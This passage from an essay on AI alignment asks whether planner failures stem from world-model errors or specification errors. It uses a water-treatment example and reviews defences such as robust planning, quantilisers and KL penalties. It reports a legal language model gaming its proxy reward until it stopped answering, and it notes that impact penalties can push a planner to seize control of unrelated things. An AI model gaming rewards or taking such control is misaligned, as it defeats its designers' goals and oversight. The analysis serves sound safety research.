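If there are two outcomes, safe water and unsafe water, and two plans that give safe water probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the only factors that satisfy both equations are 1 and 1, so the probabilities and values can't change. Baccelli proves a general result of this kind, assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which act led to it. Probabilities and values are fixed if there are at least as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as states. Sets are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted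 combination of the others.

Under the same assumptions, he shows that agents who can't influence events may also reveal their beliefs if they judge each option by the worst of several probability distributions. Such agents resemble the cautious planner that Dalrymple and colleagues want, which must satisfy its specification under a range of possible models.

But Baccelli's proof considers only re-descriptions that keep each option's expected score. Choices reveal less than that, since they show only which option ranks higher. The decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which agents rank propositions, including propositions about their own actions, allows more freedom. For scores between 0 and 1, one such re-description is

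P′(o | a) = P̂(o | a) (1 + R̂(o)) / (1 + U(a))

R′(o) = 2R̂(o) / (1 + R̂(o))

where U(a) is the plan's original expected score. Multiplying the two and adding up over the outcomes gives the new expected score, 2U(a) / (1 + U(a)). This rises whenever U(a) rises, so the plans stay in the same order.

Suppose safe water scores 1, by-products score ½ and infections score 0. One plan is certain to produce by-products, so its expected score is 0.5. Another has a 60 per cent chance of safe water and a 40 per cent chance of infections, so its expected score is 0.6. In the re-description, by-products score ⅔ and the second plan has a 75 per cent chance of safe water, so the expected scores are 0.67 and 0.75. The planner prefers the second plan either way, because the more optimistic forecast compensates for the more lenient score.

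*probability is real and value is complex* is an essay about this freedom. A comment on it explains that the older theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern doesn't have this freedom because it takes the probabilities as given.

The freedom disappears if scores can be arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low. The general re-description replaces 1 + R̂(o) with 1 + kR̂(o) for some number k, and this expression must be positive for every outcome. With such scores, only k = 0 works, which changes nothing. But Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy one completely and then gain nothing by doing more. The choices of a planner like the one they propose are therefore never enough to remove this freedom entirely.

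### A planner whose parts can be read

A good reply to the argument from decision theory is that it concerns agents whose beliefs and values we can infer only from their choices. If a planner has a separate world model and specification, engineers can open it and read both. Planner A's world model puts the probability of a wet autumn at ½, and Planner B's puts it at ⅓. Rainfall records would show that ½ is wrong, however well an adjusted score could compensate for it.

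The draft paper *realism and representations in decision theory* makes a similar point about minds. It holds that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Two agents may make the same choices for different reasons, and those reasons matter to anyone who wants to change one of the agents.

How far this reply helps depends on the planner. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, a level 3 model is a probabilistic causal model that human experts have fully audited, so anyone can look up the chance of a wet autumn. A level 1 model is a trained black-box simulator, which engineers can test against the weather without understanding how it works. At level 0 there is no separate model, and the system's assumptions about the world are implicit in its training data and code. Engineers would then have to infer those assumptions largely from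 the system's behaviour, so the argument applies again.

It also applies to the people whose goals the specification is supposed to express. Engineers can read P̂ and R̂, and they can estimate P from real outcomes, but they can't directly observe R in anyone's mind. If they learn the specification from people's choices, they face the original problem.

Many different values are compatible with the same behaviour, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the underdetermination problem. *The Pointers Problem* gives a case that no amount of observation would settle. Somebody may care about the happiness of people their choices will never affect, so those choices can't show how much they care.

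Mistakes make it harder to infer people's goals from their actions. Dalrymple and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Mindermann among others, report that many methods of learning rewards are highly sensitive to their assumptions about the source of their data. For example, an official might cut the chlorine dose whenever the river fills with organic matter because she wants people to stay healthy and wrongly believes that organic matter makes chlorine stronger. A method that assumes her beliefs are correct would have to infer that she wants people to fall ill.

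A subtler version of this mistake can turn a prediction error into a specification error. Suppose a different official makes the same choices as Planner A, because he thinks half of all autumns are wet and considers every illness equally bad. Engineers learn a specification from a long record of his choices, assuming he knows the true figure is one third. The specification that best fits the record then counts an illness in a wet autumn as twice as bad as one in a dry autumn. When the engineers combine it with an accurate world model, they get Planner B, which has a specification error in place of the official's prediction error, and the plant keeps using the high dose.

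## How can one tell which error caused a failure?

An engineer who sees only that a planner chose the high chlorine dose can't tell whether its world model predicts too many wet autumns or its specification gives too much weight to illness in wet autumns. If the world model and the specification are separate components, the engineer can check each one by comparing the predicted outcome with the real one, planning again with accurate dynamics, and scoring the same outcomes with a better judge of the goal.

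### Compare outcomes before scores

The planner has to record its forecast before it acts. At the water plant, the recorded forecast was three infections, but the hospital counted sixty after the wet autumn, so the world model was wrong. When the model correctly predicted too many by-products, the recorded forecast matched the laboratory's measurements, so the engineer has to look for the error outside the world model.

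One should compare outcomes rather than scores, because a prediction error and a specification error can cancel in the score. Suppose the model predicts 20 infections, 40 people fall ill, and the scoring system counts only half of them. The predicted score and the recorded score are both −20. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a general version of this for learned models that predict costs. The gap between imagined and real cost equals the sum of two errors, one in the costs assigned to real states and one in the predicted next states, so errors of opposite sign cancel.

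When forecasts are probabilities, engineers need a series of outcomes to tell a wrong forecast from bad luck. If the model forecasts a 2 per cent chance of an outbreak each year, five outbreaks in 50 years would be strong evidence against it, since five or more would occur only about 0.3 per cent of the time if the forecast were correct.

A wrong forecast doesn't show that the prediction error caused the bad choice. The planner might have chosen the same plan with a correct forecast, as it did in the earlier example where only repairing both components changed the dose.

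### Replan with the real dynamics

Engineers can test this by replacing the world model with the real dynamics, or with the best simulator they have, and running the planner's search again with the same specification. If the planner now chooses a good plan, the prediction error was necessary for the failure. If it still chooses a bad one, better predictions alone are not enough to prevent the failure.

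*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* includes this test on 16 simulated robot tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and ranked actions by how close they brought the scene to a target. The table gives its success rates.

| Target | Learned world model | Real simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps ahead | 40% | 41% |
| 5 steps ahead | 76% | 92% |

With the distant target, perfect predictions added only one percentage point. The paper attributes this small gain to the score. A robot may have to move its gripper away from the target before it can grasp something, so closeness after five steps is a poor measure of progress. Using a nearer target in effect gave the planner a better score, which added 36 points. Perfect predictions then added another 16. Someone who had tested the simulator only with the distant target would have concluded that the world model hardly needed improving.

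Two other differences complicate the comparison. The nearer targets came from expert demonstrations, which a planner would not normally have. The simulator runs measured the true distance of the hand and objects from the target, whereas the runs with the learned model compared images in the model's internal format.

### Rescore the same outcomes

The remaining step is to score the same outcomes with a better judge, such as an answer key, a panel of people with plenty of time, or a measurement of something the specification leaves out. If the specification scores the real outcomes high and the better judge scores them low, there is a specification error. To learn whether that error caused the choice, engineers have to plan again using the better judge's scores.

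| Accurate dynamics alone fix the choice | Better judge alone fixes it | Both together fix it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The prediction error caused the bad choice |
| No | Yes | Yes | The specification error caused it |
| No | No | Yes | Each error was enough to cause it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | It took both errors to cause it |
| No | No | No | The cause is something else |

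The result in the fourth row can occur when a model wrongly predicts that a higher dose would prevent five infections, and the specification ignores ten illnesses that the dose would cause through by-products. Correcting the model alone would keep the dose low, because the higher dose would then have no predicted benefit. Correcting the specification alone would also keep it low, because the ten illnesses would outweigh the five infections that the model still predicts the dose would prevent.

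In the last row, the search may have been too weak to find a good plan, or no good plan may have existed. A trained network may also not be pursuing its specification.

### A robot that was expected to succeed

*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested world models that generate video of what a robot arm will do. In one task, a fixed policy had to put a black bowl on a plate. The researchers moved the bowl outside the range covered by the training data, then ran the policy from 25 starting positions in a physics simulator and inside each world model. A trained classifier labelled each generated video as a success or a failure. The original world model predicted success in 36 per cent of the runs, but the policy failed all 25 runs in the simulator.

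The error might have come from the classifier instead of the video. But Liu and colleagues had tested the classifier on 500 videos of actual simulator runs, where it was right 93.6 per cent of the time and mistook 24 of 224 failures for successes. At that rate, it would have mistaken about 3 of the 25 failures for successes, but the forecast had 9. When they used the same classifier with an improved world model, trained to match the recorded consequences of actions, the forecast fell to 1 success in 25. Most of the error was therefore probably in the predicted video, although a classifier may be less reliable on generated video than on video of actual runs.

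Nobody had chosen this policy for its high forecast, so the experiment shows a prediction error but not a bad choice. In a second experiment, which comes closer to replanning, Liu and colleagues trained policies inside the original world model and the improved one, then ran them on a real robot. Across four tasks, the initial policy succeeded in 31 per cent of trials, compared with 39 per cent after training in the original model and 51 per cent after training in the improved one. The same classifier provided the reward for each task in both models, so the extra 12 percentage points came from better predictions.

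In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied both the world model and the success classifier used to train a robot policy. During training, the policy's success inside the world model kept rising while its success in the test environment lagged behind. Updating the world model with 1,000 runs of the newly trained policy narrowed this gap, and the final policy succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time on two groups of tasks. When the extra 1,000 runs came from the original policy instead, it succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time. Replacing the simple success classifier with a larger model that graded partial progress sped up early learning but led to similar final results, so the main fault seems to have been in the predictions.

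### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was a formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was right. During training, this proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. The share of 320 test questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50 to 7 per cent, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" fell from 90 to 11 per cent.

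The formula scores the finished text and makes no forecast, so one finds no error here by comparing predictions with outcomes. One can find the specification error by rescoring the same responses against the answer key.

A measure kept out of training can still hide a failure. Sahoo and Shenk recorded a "true reward" throughout training but didn't train the model on it. It gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and it stayed near zero. On the test questions, its average would have been about 0.10 before training and 0.04 afterwards, a drop too small to show most of the collapse. If a missing answer had also scored −1, the average would have fallen from 0 to −0.86.

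The model may have run out of room to answer rather than learned to avoid answering. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) and were supposed to end with the answer. The formula rewarded more words than would fit, so responses grew until they reached the limit. Sahoo and Shenk say that testing the model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations.

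Even if raising the limit brought the answers back, the error would still be in the specification, because the formula gave the cut-off text a high score without checking for an answer. Raising the limit changes what actually happens, whereas the replanning test changes only the planner's prediction.

Sahoo and Shenk did not retrain the model with a better reward, but judging by their figures, a small bonus for correct answers would probably not have been enough. The formula gives a bare "Answer: Yes" about −1.1 points, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0. A short correct answer would have needed a bonus of more than 2 points to match that average.

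### Whether the two errors get the same feedback

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, that the environment corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. For a planner, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A false prediction conflicts with what the planner later observes, and training can use the conflict to correct the world model.
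2. There is only one real environment, so these corrections push the model toward the same answer.
3. A planner with accurate predictions and a wrong goal observes what it expected, and scores the result as a success.
4. More experience will therefore improve its predictions without improving its goal.

The two cases fit this pattern. Jiang and colleagues corrected much of their world model's optimism by recording what the robot did. The legal model's formula scored about 15,000 responses during training, and none of those scores indicated a problem.

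Human correction is also evidence that a goal is wrong. Sahoo and Shenk had the right answers and could have used them in the reward. Customers who fall ill will complain, and engineers can revise the specification. This is a good reason to reject the claim that nothing can contradict a wrong goal. But somebody has to notice the problem, judge it correctly and pass that judgement to the planner.

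Prediction errors don't always get corrected automatically either, because someone must first measure the right thing. If no hospital reports infections to the water plant, its staff won't find out that there were sixty when the forecast was three.

A test that needs an observed failure is also of little use when nobody can recover from the failure. Suppose the plant's model wrongly predicts that a new chemical won't corrode the town's lead pipes. Blood tests will eventually contradict the model, but only after children have drunk the water. In the same list, Yudkowsky similarly says that people may have to align a powerful AI system on the first critical try, without the unlimited retries that science usually has.

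Other mispredictions may never be discovered, because the planner avoids the plans that would reveal them. If a model overrates a plan, the planner may choose it and the result can expose the mistake, but the planner will probably pass over a plan that the model underrates. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that pretrained world models tended to underestimate how well robot policies would do. A planner that relied on such a model could reject a policy that works, and so never produce the evidence that the prediction was wrong.

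I think the argument is right about errors that affect the plans a system carries out, as long as somebody measures the results. A plan the system never tries produces no feedback that could reveal a false prediction or a wrong score.

### What engineers can check before deployment

One warning sign is distance from the training data. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, moving the bowl outside the familiar range raised the original world model's average error over two tasks from 12 to 28 percentage points. The improved model's error stayed at 6, so distance is a reason to suspect error but doesn't measure it. Distance is a warning sign for learned specifications too, since reward models also become unreliable far from their training data.

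Distance can therefore be a sign of either error, but it doesn't show which one is present. It also doesn't help detect a hand-written specification that leaves out by-products, because the omission applies to ordinary doses as well as extreme ones. And a small distance may be falsely reassuring. Early in Sahoo and Shenk's training run, accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent while the recorded KL divergence from the original model was only about 0.007.

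*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain conditions. If visibility gets worse, the car has to detect the change and work out what it means for safe driving. A distance measure helps only with detecting the change.

Disagreement among several models is more specific. Suppose each world model's forecast differs from the truth by a shared error *b* and an independent error with variance σ². The spread of the forecasts can be used to estimate σ² but not *b*. For example, five models fitted to dry years may all predict two to four infections for a wet autumn in which sixty people will fall ill. Similarly, five reward models trained by people who overrate long answers will all give long answers high scores.

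Disagreement among world models points to a prediction error, whatever the specification. When reward models disagree, the cause is usually a specification error, but it can also be a bad prediction. For example, if the world model produces an image of something that could never happen, the reward models may disagree about it because none of them has seen anything like it.

Engineers can also train a detector for bad predictions. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared generated robot videos with recordings of the same actions, then trained a network to estimate how unreliable a new video is. They note that a failed task does not necessarily mean the video is faulty, since the world model may have predicted the failure correctly. For the same reason, the detector would not alert engineers to a rise in by-products that the model predicted accurately.

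A world model can produce realistic images and still be unsafe to plan with. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking whether a learned environment ranks policies in the right order. To check this, Liu and colleagues ran the same policies in their world models and in the simulator. For one type of policy, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.53 with the original model and 0.91 with the improved one. This check tests the world model's predictions, as long as the model and the simulator use the same definition of success.

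Engineers can audit a specification by writing or generating descriptions of outcomes and comparing the specification's scores with people's judgements. A description such as "no infections, by-products at three times the safe level" would expose the water plant's omission. Because the description states the outcome directly, the audit uses no world model and so detects only specification errors.

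A similar check could have exposed the flaw in the legal model's reward before training began. Somebody could have used the formula to score a correct one-line answer and a long, jargon-filled response with no answer. Sahoo and Shenk prove from the formula that never answering is an optimal strategy if a response without an answer can contain as many citations, jargon terms and words as a response with one.

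The check has to be independent of the reward it is meant to test. One of Sahoo and Shenk's warning measures depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured, so it soon neared its maximum and stopped being informative. Another checked whether citations looked plausible. All 12 case names extracted from the trained model's responses to 84 questions passed, though some looked like garbled versions of real cases.

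Audits also have trouble with rare flaws. A sample of 300 random scenarios has a 95 per cent chance of including a flaw that appears in 1 per cent of possible scenarios, but only a 3 per cent chance of including one that appears in 1 in 10,000. A planner that compares 10,000 equally random plans has a 63 per cent chance of encountering the rarer flaw.

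## Does naming the error tell a designer which defence to use?

Suppose engineers have found out whether a failure came from the world model or the specification. For that knowledge to settle which defence they should use, three things must be true:

1. Each defence corrects one of the two errors and not the other.
2. Engineers can find out which error their planner has.
3. Defending against that error works better than a general defence that needs no diagnosis.

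The second holds reasonably well when the two components are separate and somebody can observe the outcomes. The first and third are more doubtful, because several common defences act on both errors.

### Planning for the worst world model

One defence against a wrong world model is to plan with many. Engineers collect a set M of models that all fit the data, and the planner scores each plan by the model that is worst for it:

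worst-case score of a = minimum over P̂ in M of Σ P̂(o | a) R̂(o)

It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case score. Researchers call a planning problem of this form a *robust decision process*.

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to express both Bayesian uncertainty, which gives each possibility a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can give probabilities. They suggest using Knightian uncertainty for human behaviour, since a model of people is unlikely to be both readable and accurate. The model would list what each person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier would check a plan against every combination of those actions. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions, is one way to combine the two kinds of uncertainty. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, gives the example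 of a model that can be right that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the temperature itself.

Suppose the engineers at the water plant replace the predicted 0.02 chance of infections with a range from 0.02 to 0.12, which includes the real chance of 0.10. The high dose then has a worst-case score of 0.88 and a real score of 0.90, so the guarantee holds. But the planner still chooses the high dose, which is worth only 0.10 to the designers, over the lower dose, which scores 0.60 and is worth 0.30. Widening the set of possibilities to include any level of by-products would leave the high dose's score at 0.88, because the score doesn't count by-products.

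The same set is useful once the specification is right. If the chance of by-products ranges from 0.28 to 0.42, the high dose has a worst-case true value of 0.46 − 0.42 = 0.04, so the planner switches to the lower dose, provided its forecast for that dose is reliable. Correcting the specification alone had not been enough, because the single model gave the high dose a value of 0.42.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

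A simpler method keeps one model and subtracts points wherever its predictions are uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a method of this kind for learning from a fixed set of data, and proved that the learned policy can do about as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is low. *MOReL*, from the same year, used a pessimistic model that discourages the planner from leaving known regions. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), MOPO-style methods usually estimate u by training several models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ.

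The penalty can make the planner's score a lower bound on the real total reward. At each step, the model may overstate the average value of the next state by some amount G. The sum of G along the model's simulated runs is exactly the amount by which the model overstates the total reward. So if λu is at least G at every step, the penalised total cannot exceed the real one. *WOMBET* (2026) uses such a bound in a planner that generates practice data for a new task, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots.

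The bound fails wherever u is too small. For example, five models fitted to dry years would make similar predictions for a wet autumn, so the penalty would be almost zero. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that poor estimates of uncertainty often make these methods perform worse. Even where the bound holds, it applies to the specification's score, which can be high while the water is unsafe.

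Caution can also prevent a planner from discovering something better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the data come from it. The models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the second machine, so a large enough penalty for disagreement makes the agent play the first one forever. An agent that maximises its average reward over the models will try the second machine and then settle on the better one. Suppose it has 100 plays and spends ten of them on the trial. It wins about 46 times if the second machine pays out 10 per cent of the time, and about 90 times if it pays out 90 per cent of the time. The cautious agent wins about 50 times in either case.

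Ni and colleagues built a full algorithm on this principle. Across 33 standard datasets it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it had the best results to date on seven. On the realistic tasks it did best with poor data and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of actions. It still uses disagreement between models, but only to decide when to stop an imagined run. The comparison favours exploration partly because a bad play does little harm, whereas a water plant can't try an unknown dose ten times and then settle on the better one.

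### A defence that worked for the wrong reason

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether uncertainty penalties correct the error they were designed for. They replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which removed the uncertainty and reduced the penalties to zero. Performance should have improved, but the methods failed completely in most environments.

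The cause was a shortcut these methods take to stop prediction errors from building up. They simulate only short runs of k steps, starting from states in the data. The agent can reach some states only at step k. It uses an estimate of the reward that will follow from such a state but never tries an action there, so nothing corrects the estimate. It then favours actions that lead to the most overrated of these states, and the error spreads to earlier states. The estimates became so large that only rewards of around 100 million could have explained them, yet the rewards in the simulated runs stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones.

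The dynamics and the rewards were both correct, so the main fault was in how the agent calculated long-term value. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mostly been containing this fault by accident. Their own remedy is to make the value estimates pessimistic, which still works when the model is perfect. Engineers who trusted the usual diagnosis would have improved the model and unknowingly lost the protection the penalties gave.

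### Planning under doubt about the goal

Designers can also plan with a set of possible goals. In *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the planner treats the written specification as evidence about the goal. A candidate goal gets a high probability if following the written specification would have achieved it well in the situations the designers had in mind.

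In the plant with four doses, by-products cause no illness at doses of 1 and 2, but make 25 people ill at a dose of 3 and 60 at a dose of 4. The engineers were thinking of the lower two doses when they wrote a specification that counts only infections. At those doses, the specification works equally well whether or not by-product illnesses matter, so the planner should consider both possible goals, minimising infections alone and minimising infections plus by-product illnesses. If the two goals are equally likely and the infection forecasts are accurate, the expected number of cases that matter is 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 at a dose of 3, 35 at a dose of 4 and 20 at a dose of 2, so the planner stays at 2.

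The faulty straight-line forecast predicts no infections at a dose of 3, which lowers the average harm for that dose to 12.5. The planner therefore chooses it, and 35 people fall ill. A planner that judged each dose by its worst result across the goals would still choose 2, because that result is 20 for a dose of 2 and 25 for a dose of 3. Both methods also require somebody to have listed by-products as something that might matter.

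Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define a set of goals without listing them. They start from a reference policy that people already trust to some degree, and assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy over the situations this policy visits. Scale both rewards so that under the reference policy they average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is then

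R = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × Z

where Z is an unknown quantity that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let E be the new policy's average proxy reward, and let χ² measure how far its visits to each situation differ from those of the reference policy. The part of this difference that is unrelated to the proxy has size √(χ² − E²). In the worst case, Z is lowest exactly where the new policy goes more often, so the guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

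rE − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²)

For example, let r = 0.6 and E = 1. If χ² is 1.25, the guarantee is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the policy earns the same proxy reward by departing further from the reference policy, so that χ² is 2, the guarantee falls to −0.2. In situations that the reference policy never visits, the correlation does not constrain the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

Liu and colleagues compared a planner that maximises this guarantee with ORPO, an earlier method that optimises one proxy and penalises √χ². The scores below are relative to the reference policy, which scores zero. The worst-case figures leave out situations that the reference policy never visits.

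| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, worst-case planner | Worst-case reward, ORPO | Worst-case reward, worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood sugar control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

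The worst cases improved in all five tasks, but in three of them the designers would have got less of what they wanted. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because its settings were chosen using the true reward, which engineers normally don't have.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed r. In unscaled units, the reference policy scored −12.0 on the pandemic task. The worst-case planner scored −11.0 with r set to 0.7, but −18.5 with r set to 0.1. Excessive caution, which Liu and colleagues blame for such losses, can't fully explain that score. Copying the reference policy guarantees an improvement of zero, so an exact solution with r set too low would never do worse than that policy. Either the real correlation was below 0.1, or the training did not find the exact solution.

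### Limiting what a plan can gain or change

An *impact penalty* subtracts points for every difference between the world after the plan and the world if the planner had done nothing. It can penalise by-products even if nobody has specified that they are bad. Suppose the plant now uses a dose of 2, its forecasts are accurate, and the penalty is half a point for each person added to or removed from the number ill from either cause. Raising the dose to 3 would cut infections from 20 to 10 and add 25 by-product illnesses. The penalty for those 35 changes is 17.5, so the plan scores −10 − 17.5 = −27.5. Leaving the dose at 2 scores −20, which is better.

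The penalty applies to good changes too. Suppose an ultraviolet lamp would cut infections from 20 to 4 without any by-products. Doing nothing scores −20. With a penalty of half a point per change, the lamp scores −4 − 8 = −12, so the planner installs it. With a penalty of one and a half points, the lamp scores −28, so the planner leaves twenty people ill. The planner also has to predict what would happen with and without its action, so if its model is wrong, it can miss an impact or count one that isn't real. The penalty can also give the planner a reason to take control of things unrelated to its task, so that they turn out as it predicted they would if it did not act.

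Dalrymple and colleagues' bounded specifications limit the gain instead. A planner that needs only a 55 per cent chance of a year without infections gains nothing by searching further once it finds a plan that passes. At the water plant, though, both the high and the low dose pass such a test, so the planner no longer prefers the dose with more by-products but may still choose it.

Other designs remove a particular incentive. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring a system's beliefs instead of its sensor readings. Another design calculates the score as if certain variables had not changed. If the planner scores every plan as though nobody had treated the sampling pipe, treating that pipe does not raise the score. Such a design corrects the specification, but it relies on the world model to identify which pipe feeds the sampler.

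### Defences that need no diagnosis

*All I know is Goodhart*, an essay on AI alignment, examines how much a planner can achieve by knowing only that its proxy is flawed. Suppose a default plan is worth 0, and on the proxy a moderate plan scores 6 and the top plan scores 10. If each score is as likely to be too low as too high, the planner should still choose the top plan. But if it also knows that maximising the proxy leaves the designers worse off than the default, the top plan must be worth less than 0, and the planner should switch to the moderate one. A commenter objects that this information concerns only one plan, and that the next plan the planner finds may exploit the proxy differently.

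A *quantiliser*, which the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, does not need to know which plans are bad. It starts from a distribution γ over plans that people consider fairly safe, such as the plans that human operators tend to choose. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. Let Q(a) be its probability of picking plan a, and let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. The limit on the expected cost takes two steps:

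Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q, so Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the average cost of the original plans. This bound holds regardless of why a plan is costly. Suppose the earlier planner compares 10,000 plans, ten of which look best because the world model is wrong about them. A maximiser always picks one of the ten. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 100, so it has a 10 per cent chance of choosing one of them. The chance would be the same if the ten plans had instead exploited a loophole in the specification.

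This protection lowers the average score. With normally distributed scores, the top 1 per cent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 averages 3.9. The limit also weakens quickly if the quantiliser makes a fresh choice at each step, since a sequence of n choices can become up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as before. If ordinary operators sometimes poison the town, the quantiliser may do so more often.

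Early stopping limits the search without needing a starting distribution, but somebody has to decide when to stop. Another comment on *All I know is Goodhart* gives an example in which the true goal is x + 2y and the proxy is x. At the start x is 2 and y is 10, and their sum can't exceed 20. Raising x to 10 raises the true goal from 22 to 30. Beyond that point, x displaces y, and at x = 20 the true goal has fallen to 20. If the sum had already been at its limit at the start, it would have been best to stop immediately. Someone who knows both formulas still can't choose when to stop without knowing how far the sum is from its limit or watching the true goal. Karwowski and colleagues avoid this problem in their stopping rule by assuming a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

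For language models, the most common general defence is a *KL penalty*, which subtracts points as the distribution of answers moves away from the original one. Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can fail when the proxy's error has a heavy tail. Suppose that in the original distribution, the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t³. A score above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Train the model to produce such answers once in a thousand times:

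- The average proxy score rises by about 1,000 or more.
- The KL divergence is roughly 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹⁸), or about 0.03.
- If true values lie between 0 and 1, the average true value changes by at most 0.001.

The KL penalty is negligible and the score is enormous, but the designers gain almost nothing. With a normal tail, scores that high would be so improbable that the KL divergence would rise faster than the score. Again, it makes no difference whether the heavy tail comes from forecasts or the specification.

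The χ² measure is much more sensitive to rare answers. In this example χ² is about 0.001²/10⁻¹⁸, or 10¹², and its square root is one million, far more than the 1,000 points gained. This is a good reason to prefer the penalties in ORPO and in Liu and colleagues' method when tails may be heavy. General defences of this kind also did better than one aimed at the specification in Liu and colleagues' language model task. The original model had a true score of 15.97. Combining several reward models, the defence aimed at the specification, raised it to 16.12, while ORPO raised it to 16.51 and the worst-case planner to 16.32.

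Staying close to familiar behaviour also helps against prediction errors, since a world model is usually most accurate there. Penalties for uncertain predictions can likewise help against specification errors. If the planner assumes that any untried dose might cause 25 infections, it stays at a dose of 2 and so avoids the by-products, even though its specification still omits them. The first premise is therefore false for any defence that works by keeping the planner close to familiar behaviour.

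### Four kinds against two errors

Garrabrant suggested a remedy for each of the four kinds. The table sets his remedies beside those that depend on the error.

| Kind | Garrabrant's remedy | If the error is in prediction | If the error is in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Keep the highest-scoring option, find a closer proxy, and use a second proxy with independent errors to estimate its value | Collect more data and shrink noisy forecasts | Remove points for irrelevant features and judge results by another standard |
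| Extremal | Choose a high score that is still close to ordinary cases, by quantilising or regularising | Test the model at extremes, plan for the worst model or penalise uncertainty | Add what is missing, or plan for a set of goals |
| Causal | Select among existing cases, or check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it | Correct the causal map by experiment | Score the goal instead of the reading, and remove the gain from tampering |
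| Adversarial | Keep the proxy secret from adversaries who are not too clever | Forecast how others will respond | Count gamed results as failures |

Knowing which kind of Goodhart failure they face tells designers how to search for a plan, but knowing whether it is a prediction error or a specification error does not. They should still take the top plan if the failure is only regressional, but should search less hard and stop short of that plan if it is extremal. Searching less hard is little help in adversarial Goodhart if the adversary can put the flawed plan first on the list. In causal Goodhart, what matters is which part of the world the plan acts on.

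A designer can work out what to repair from the error, but often not from the kind of Goodhart failure. The four-dose plant has an extremal failure in each component, and correcting only its infection forecasts would make more people ill. Garrabrant's remedies treat the proxy as a single quantity, and someone using exam grades may have nothing more than that. The last two columns are useful only to people who can examine a forecast and a scoring rule separately.

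For adversarial failures, the remedies can also conflict, since keeping a proxy secret makes people's responses harder to forecast.

### What a diagnosis is worth

The ultraviolet lamp example shows how a diagnosis can work better than general caution. Suppose the four-dose plant, with its faulty infection forecasts and incomplete specification, can also install an ultraviolet lamp, which it has never tried. The model correctly predicts four infections with the lamp.

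| Defence | Planner's choice | People ill |
|---|---|---|
| None | Dose of 3 | 35 |
| Assume that any untried plan might cause 25 infections | Dose of 2 | 20 |
| Count by-product illnesses | Lamp | 4 |
| Both | Dose of 2 | 20 |

The planner needs only the better specification to find the lamp. Adding the second defence, caution about predictions, makes sixteen more people ill because it rules out the lamp as well as the high doses.

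Now suppose the model is wrong about the lamp because cloudy water blocks the light. Correcting only the specification then gives the worst result, with 50 people falling ill, compared with 20 under either cautious planner. So the third premise depends on how confident the engineers are in the diagnosis. If they are sure that the forecast for the lamp is sound and are right, correcting only the specification saves 16 people from illness. If they are wrong, it makes 30 more people ill than caution would have.

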